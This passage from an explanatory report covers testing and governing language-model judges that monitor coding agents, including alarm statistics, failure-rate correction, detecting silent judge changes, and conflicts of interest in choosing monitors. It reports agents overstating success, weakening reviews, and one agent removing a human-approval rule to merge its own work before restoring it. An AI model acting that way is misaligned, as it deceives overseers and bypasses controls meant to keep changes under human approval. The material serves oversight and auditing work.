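His design does solve another problem with inserted failures, which is that a judge can get perfect recall by flagging everything. Every altered run has a clean original, so he could subtract the share of originals that a judge flagged from the share of altered runs it flagged. He calls the difference paired discrimination, and it is zero for a judge that flags everything.

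| Judge | Recall | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, shown only the request and final message | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, shown every step and told to check each one | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same view and instructions | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The first two rows are for the same model. In four of the six types of fault, the final message was identical to the original, so a judge that read only the message could not have detected the fault. It still had a recall of 34% to 76% on those faults, because it flagged the clean runs just as often. A customer who inserts faults should keep the original runs and score both versions.

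Studies of natural failures are a useful check on the inserted ones. Transluce searched 8,600 coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened a review of their work. In one case, an agent removed the rule that a person must approve changes to the main branch, merged its own work and then put the rule back. Agents often justified such steps as pragmatic, and a lenient judge may accept that kind of explanation. Transluce also found omissions hard to catch, such as an agent calling its work ready without running a required review, because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something missing. An editing model told to insert a dangerous action may rarely produce an omission.

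The same study shows why the test cases should come from the customer's own sessions. Using the same rubric and judge, Transluce found overstated success in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of its own staff's sessions. For weakened reviews, the rates were 14.7% and 0.7%. The sessions differed in users, tasks and project rules, so the lower rates don't show that Transluce's agents behave better. A payments company's rates could also be different. The judge was another model, Claude Opus 5, so the number of failures it missed is unknown.

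A practical compromise is to measure recall on inserted failures and then test the judge on every natural failure the company has, even if there are only 15. If the judge catches 92% of the inserted failures but only six of the 15 natural ones, the inserted failures are probably too easy.

### How many alarms are right

Recall and the false-positive rate do not tell a reviewer how many alarms will be genuine. That also depends on how common failures are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor has 93% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In 100,000 actions:

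- 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 93 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 999 of them.
- 93 of the 1,092 flags are right, or 8.5%.

Reviewers who find that eleven alarms out of twelve are false may soon stop reading them carefully. Raising recall to 100% would increase the share of correct alarms to only 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 48%.

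The example's 1% false-positive rate is too high for Watcher's default configuration. In that configuration, Watcher blocks so few of Apollo Research's everyday actions that its false-positive rate there would be about 0.1% even if every block were wrong. The company doesn't say how many of the blocks were right. A customer with a new judge can measure this by having people check every alarm for a month.

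*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe runs. It attributes this to monitors being designed to flag borderline cases so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. Test collections usually contain a much higher proportion of failures than ordinary traffic does, so the share of alarms that are false could be higher in daily use.

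### Estimating the real failure rate

To estimate how often the agents really fail, a company can turn round the earlier formula for the share of cases a judge flags. Rogan and Gladen devised this correction for medical screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges:

estimated rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

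Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Suppose two judges score the same traffic:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 99% |
| Actions flagged | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Calculation | (0.030 − 0.02) / 0.91 | (0.018 − 0.01) / 0.74 |
| Estimated failure rate | 1.10% | 1.08% |

Replacing judge A with judge B cuts the flagged share by 40%, but the estimated failure rate hardly moves.

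The estimate is only as good as the error rates that go into it. If judge A's specificity were 97.5% instead of 98%, the estimate would halve to 0.55%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, which in this setting is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the flagged share of n actions, θ is the estimated failure rate, q₀ and q₁ are the specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless cases and failures used to measure them. For judge A, with 10,000 actions, 500 labelled harmless cases and 100 labelled failures, the estimate is 1.1% plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.5%. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, the middle term. Labelling 5,000 harmless cases instead of 500 would cut the margin to about 0.6 points, while labelling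 more failures would hardly change it. When failures are rare, a labelling budget is better spent on harmless cases for estimating the failure rate, and on failures for comparing judges' recall.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of failures changes, if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they don't. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind.

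The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correction formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies any error in the numerator. A different method, which used human labels for each model's own answers, got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, estimating it at about 15 points.

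A company that compares Claude Code with Codex therefore needs the judge's error rates for each agent separately, which is another reason to use the grid. Fiedler recommends reporting both rates and J with their confidence intervals, along with the difference in J between the models. If J is low or clearly differs between the models, the company should make a weaker claim. A monitor that never flags anything, like the food-ordering gate, has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and can't estimate how many failures there are.

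### When the model behind the name changes

An acceptance test applies to the judge as it was on the day of the test. Providers retire old versions, and some model names are aliases that always point to the latest one. Models under other names can also change without notice, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only open models partly for this reason. A customer can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version, where the provider offers one, and noting its retirement date.

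An endpoint, the address where software sends requests, may also serve something other than the model it names. A company that hosts open models may use a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely and is cheaper to run. A customer's own model gateway may switch to a fallback model during an outage. The dashboard may still show the name of the model the monitor requested.

The same model can behave differently when the software running it changes. Mohammadi ran Qwen2.5 14B with the same prompt on two versions of a program for serving models. On faults that left the final message unchanged, the judge's flag rate fell from 34–76%, depending on the fault, to 20–26%. A locally hosted judge therefore still needs to be checked after an update.

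The customer can detect such changes by regularly scoring a fixed set of cases. Suppose it picks 200 cases, many of them close to the threshold, where a small change in the judge is most likely to alter the verdict. At acceptance it runs them ten times and finds that two runs typically differ on four verdicts, or 2%. Some weeks later, a new run differs from one of those ten on 14 verdicts. If the judge hadn't changed, fewer than one run in 10,000 would differ on 14 or more. If 12 of the 14 verdicts went from "block" to "allow", the judge has probably become more lenient, since chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1.3% of the time.

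Scores contain more information than verdicts, and a permutation test can use it. For each case, the company calculates the gap between the average score in the accepted runs and the average in the new runs. It then shuffles the "old" and "new" labels within each case thousands of times, recalculating the gaps each time. If the real gaps are larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the judge has changed. The same method works on the judge's written explanations if the company replaces the gap in scores with a measure of how much two sets of texts differ. This can reveal a substitute model that gives similar scores but writes differently. For an open model, the company can also compare the endpoint with its own copy, run from the published weights.

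A company that runs such a test every week should demand strong evidence. At the usual 5% level, it would get two or three false warnings a year even if the judge never changed. A 0.1% level would give one in about 20 years, but it would miss some small changes. The test cases should also look like ordinary traffic, since an unscrupulous provider could recognise an obvious test and send it to the right model. A positive result only shows that something changed. It could be a different model, a compressed copy, new serving software or an altered prompt. To find out which, the customer has to ask the provider or check its own settings.

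### When to test again

Fiedler distinguishes between replacing the judge and replacing the agent it monitors. The customer can test a new judge on the old labelled cases without collecting new human labels. A new agent acts differently, so the old cases may no longer represent it, and people have to label some of its work. Upgrading the agent therefore takes more work to test, and it is probably the change that companies make most often.

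| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Nothing known | The 200 fixed cases, weekly |
| Serving software, hosting company or model gateway | The fixed cases, then the full test if verdicts have shifted |
| Judge model or version | The full test on the existing labelled cases, with a new threshold, and the live runs |
| Rubric, including the customer's own additions | The full test on the existing cases, with people relabelling any whose correct score has changed |
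| Threshold only | A recalculation from the stored scores, checked on cases not used to choose it |
| Monitored model or its software | New cases from the new agent, with human labels, and the live runs |
| Kind of work, such as a first project with customer data | New local cases of that kind |
| A sudden rise or fall in alarms | The fixed cases first, then a human check of recent alarms and a random sample of unflagged actions |

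A company that changes the judge and the agent in the same week should still test each change separately. If it scores the new agent's actions with both the old judge and the new one, it can tell whether a rise in alarms came from the agent or the judge. It should do this before the provider retires the old judge.

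## Who should choose the judge: the AI provider, the customer or a third party

Whoever tests a judge also decides which candidates to try, which results count and what to deploy afterwards. The company that makes the agent, the company that uses it, or an outside vendor or auditor could make these decisions. Each has some reason to prefer a judge that raises few alarms.

### What each chooser knows and wants

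The AI provider knows the agent best. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and which failures turned up in unpublished tests, and its customers mostly don't. But a provider that also supplies the judge is grading its own product. It benefits from a lenient judge, which makes the agent look safer and interrupts users less, so they use it more, although a strict judge would protect it from a public disaster. The provider can also change the judge model or the fixed part of the rubric on its own servers, and the customer might notice only a change in the number of blocked actions.

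AI providers don't always put sales first. Anthropic published auto mode's 17% miss rate, which it could have withheld to protect sales.

The customer knows things the provider cannot, such as which database is live and what the developer meant by "clean up old branches". It also suffers much of the damage when a judge misses something. But people within the customer's company want different things from the judge. An engineering manager with a deadline wants fewer interruptions, a compliance officer may want a clean record, and a security team wants to catch attacks. If the manager controls the settings, he can change the model, raise the threshold for flagging an action or exempt a tool without the company's own clients knowing.

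A monitoring vendor can see how judges perform for many customers, which neither the provider nor any single customer can do. It has a reason to make the judge strict, because alarms show that the product is useful, but also a reason to make it lenient when engineers are annoyed enough to cancel. It can change the default judge and the rubric with each release. An auditor may know less about the agents and also has to worry about income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the question with CNBC (2026) of whether an auditor's business will dry up after an unfavourable report.

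### How a careful team ends up with a lenient judge

A customer can choose a weak judge even if nobody wants one. Suppose a payments company tries judge P in March and judge Q in April. Its agents take 10,000 actions each month, ten of which are dangerous.

| | Judge P, March | Judge Q, April |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Dangerous actions flagged | 9 | 6 |
| Total alarms | 69 | 26 |
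| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 23% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 1 | 4 |

The team checks every alarm, so it knows the figures in the first four rows. It doesn't know those in the last row, because nobody reads the actions that the judge passed. Judge Q raises fewer alarms, and a larger share of them are right. The drop from nine real catches to six looks as if fewer bad actions occurred that month. The team keeps Q, and the compliance report shows a fall in flagged actions, which looks like an improvement.

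The same thing happens with smaller decisions. Engineers complain about false alarms the day they occur, and the team responds by raising a threshold or exempting a tool. Nobody complains about a missed failure until it does damage, which may be months later or never, so the adjustments tend to make the judge flag less. Running both judges on the same labelled cases, as in an acceptance test, would have exposed Q's misses, but the team has to be willing to pay for the test.

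A company that supplies its own judge model doesn't thereby make its governance review independent. It may tell its board or a regulator that an independent model reviews its agents, but if the engineering department under review picked that model, the department can also reject a strict one, and it controls the settings that turn a score into an alarm. The review lacks independence even if the judge comes from another developer and makes quite different mistakes from the agent.

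### Whether customers have the best reason to choose well

One reply is that customers lose most from a bad monitor and so have the strongest reason to want a good one. This is largely true for damage to the customer's own property. A company whose agent deletes its production database pays for the recovery itself, so it has a reason to prevent such damage even without regulation.

The argument is weaker when the damage falls on other people. In the example, choosing P over Q means 40 more false alarms a month and three more catches. Say each false alarm costs $50 in staff time, each missed failure does damage h, and the company bears a share s of that damage. P is the cheaper choice for the company only if:

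3 × s × h > 40 × $50

If a failure causes $5,000 of damage on average and the company bears all of it, P saves the company $15,000 for $2,000. If the failures leak cardholders' details and the company bears only a tenth of the damage, P saves it $1,500 for the same $2,000. Q is then cheaper for the company, although P would still prevent $15,000 of damage in total.

In the July attack, OpenAI had left monitors off, and Hugging Face suffered the break-in. In November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawsuits like this come only after somebody has found the harm and traced it to its source.

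Even when s is 1, the person who picks the judge may not be affected by the loss. For example, a manager may benefit from a monitor that raises few alerts, then move to another job before the database is lost.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Economists have tested what happens when the party under inspection loses the right to choose its inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this. They took 473 factories around two cities and placed about half of them, at random, under new rules for two years:

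- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below what it cost to take the measurements properly.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

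Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, and 73% of the readings fell just below it. When the colleges re-measured, 59% of the factories were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

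Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. But even under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-measurements.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Re-checks do little if a factory can still rehire auditors known for leniency, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years running, but false reports continued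 because the factory could choose another lenient firm.

### What carries over to judge models

Like a Gujarat factory, a BYOM customer chooses its checker, pays for it and can drop it. If customers prefer models that raise few alarms, vendors gain by making those models the default, and AI developers gain by training their models to flag less. Customers can also underspend on checking, as the factories did by paying low fees, if they install the cheapest judge and send it too little of the session to reach a sound verdict.

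But a judge model has no clients to keep, unlike a Gujarat auditor, who could shade a report to keep one. It scores the force-push the same way no matter who selected it, unless somebody writes the consequences of the score into its prompt. Gupta and colleagues found that doing so could make judges more lenient. People introduce the distortion when they choose the model and its settings. Paying for accuracy therefore can't improve the judge, although a company could tie part of a vendor's fee to the results of re-checks. Gujarat's auditors became more honest when the rules changed, but somebody has to replace a lenient judge or adjust its threshold.

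Re-checking a judge's rating is also harder than re-checking a smoke reading. A college could measure the same smoke with the same kind of instrument and get close to the true value, but no instrument measures how severe a force-push is. A second judge may share the first one's mistakes, so people have to settle at least some of the disagreements.

The largest difference may be that Gujarat's audit reports went to a regulator that could fine a factory or cut off its electricity, so an accurate audit could have consequences. A monitor's scores usually stay inside the company that runs it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, let alone to software.

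### What bank regulators ask for

Banks have a similar problem, because the people who build a credit model have an interest in its approval. American regulators replaced their guidance on model risk management in April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists four withdrawn documents, including the guidance banks had followed since 2011, so a policy that still cites it is out of date.

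The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), now in force, calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The guidance mentions the different incentives of development and validation groups as a possible conflict of interest, and tells banks to set out who is responsible for what. It does not require a separate validation department, because it ties the quality of a validation to the rigour of the review rather than to how the bank is organised. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor won't show them the code.

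None of this binds a company that runs a language model as a judge. The guidance mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards, and leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. For those systems, each bank has to choose its own controls.

The idea is still worth borrowing, particularly the part about standing. At the payments company, the person who validates a new judge should not report to the manager whose agents the judge will interrupt. To provide effective challenge, that person also needs the power to reject the manager's preferred judge, because expertise and a written objection are not enough.

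### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies ran into the same conflict with human reviewers. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

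Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture agreed under that deal to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude, and that it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore reduce Accenture's sales in another part of its business.

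On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions. AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, though nobody has shown that it softened a finding. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the press releases about the partnership did not address this conflict of interest. Anthropic acknowledges the funding problem. It pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, much as it came from a central fund in Gujarat.

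An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on them for the access it needs to do its work, and it could lose that access if it offends them. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

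The companies control what evaluators may publish, too, and the terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, roughly like employees in risk assessment | No veto, but Anthropic can require defined redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
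| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |

The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from helping rival developers. Readers cannot check that reason, but they know the evidence is missing because METR had negotiated the right to discuss redactions.

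OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves who is on the assessors' teams and decides which staff they may talk to. Thezvi welcomes the projects but considers them well short of Altman's promise, partly because none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Employees may also be wary of talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

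Apollo Research's monitor, Watcher, already relies on OpenAI's models as judges, and the company now also depends on OpenAI for access to unreleased models. A customer who chooses Watcher to avoid OpenAI's built-in reviewer gets a vendor that still has a stake in the verdict, though a smaller one than OpenAI's.

Governments could take the choice away from companies. California passed two laws in 2026, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress also provides for verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the idea, told CNBC that without government oversight the evaluators could come to depend on the large laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence would set a minimum standard for auditors, but a company could still shop among the licensed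 ones, as Gujarat's factories did among certified auditors.

### Remedies and what they cost

Every possible chooser has a conflict of interest, so it makes sense to divide the job. The customer can run the judge and explain what the customer's systems do, someone outside the reviewed department can select the judge, and a third person can re-check the judge's work. Paying for the judge from a central security budget also helps, because the engineering manager then has no reason to prefer a cheap one.

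A company can also run the judge on its own servers under a rubric that it cannot edit. The vendor, an insurer or a large client would control the text. Transcripts stay in-house, and nobody at the company can soften the criteria under deadline pressure. Watcher's fixed prompts come close to this, but to be useful, the restriction also has to cover the thresholds, the model and the list of exempt tools. The drawback is that mistakes in the rubric take longer to fix. If it gives a score of 8 to every use of the company's deployment tool, the engineers have to ask for an exception and put up with the alarms until they get it.

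A second judge can serve the same purpose as Gujarat's re-checks by scoring a random sample of sessions, including those the first judge passed. The department under review should neither pick the second judge nor know which sessions are in the sample. At July's price of $0.42 a session for Claude Opus 4.8, re-scoring 20% of 10,000 sessions would cost $840. If the first judge flagged 10 of those 2,000 sessions and the second flagged 40, people would have at least 30 disagreements to read, which would take about eight hours at 15 minutes each. People need to read these sessions because the gap could mean that the first judge flags too few or that the second flags too many. A bank that can't send transcripts outside will need to host both models.

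A less demanding option is for the company to tell its clients or auditor which judge, version, rubric and thresholds it uses, which tools it exempts and when it last changed any of these. It should also say how many judges it tried and why it rejected the others, since a judge picked from eight candidates for its low alarm rate deserves more suspicion than one picked in advance. Some evaluators of AI models already follow a voluntary disclosure standard, AEF-1. In a disclosure under it, the nonprofit SecureBio reported that it had four working days to test OpenAI's Astra model, against the 20 or more that the standard describes as often necessary. Readers could take that into account when deciding how much to rely on the result. An attacker who knew which model was the judge could practise on it, so some details are better given to an auditor in confidence than published.

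Rotation is the weakest remedy on its own, because an engineering department that picks each new judge can replace one lenient model with another. Each change also requires another round of testing. Random assignment would be closer to what worked in Gujarat. The security team could approve three judges and have the software send each session to one of them at random, so that no department could avoid the strictest one. If one judge flagged far fewer sessions than the others, the team would see the difference within weeks, because all three would be reviewing the same mix of work. But the company would have to test and maintain three judges instead of one.

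A firm with five engineers has no separate department to choose the judge. It can still write down the miss rate it will accept before it tries any judges, which makes it harder to justify choosing one just because it raises few alerts. It can also ask a client or an outside engineer to pick the sessions for re-checking.
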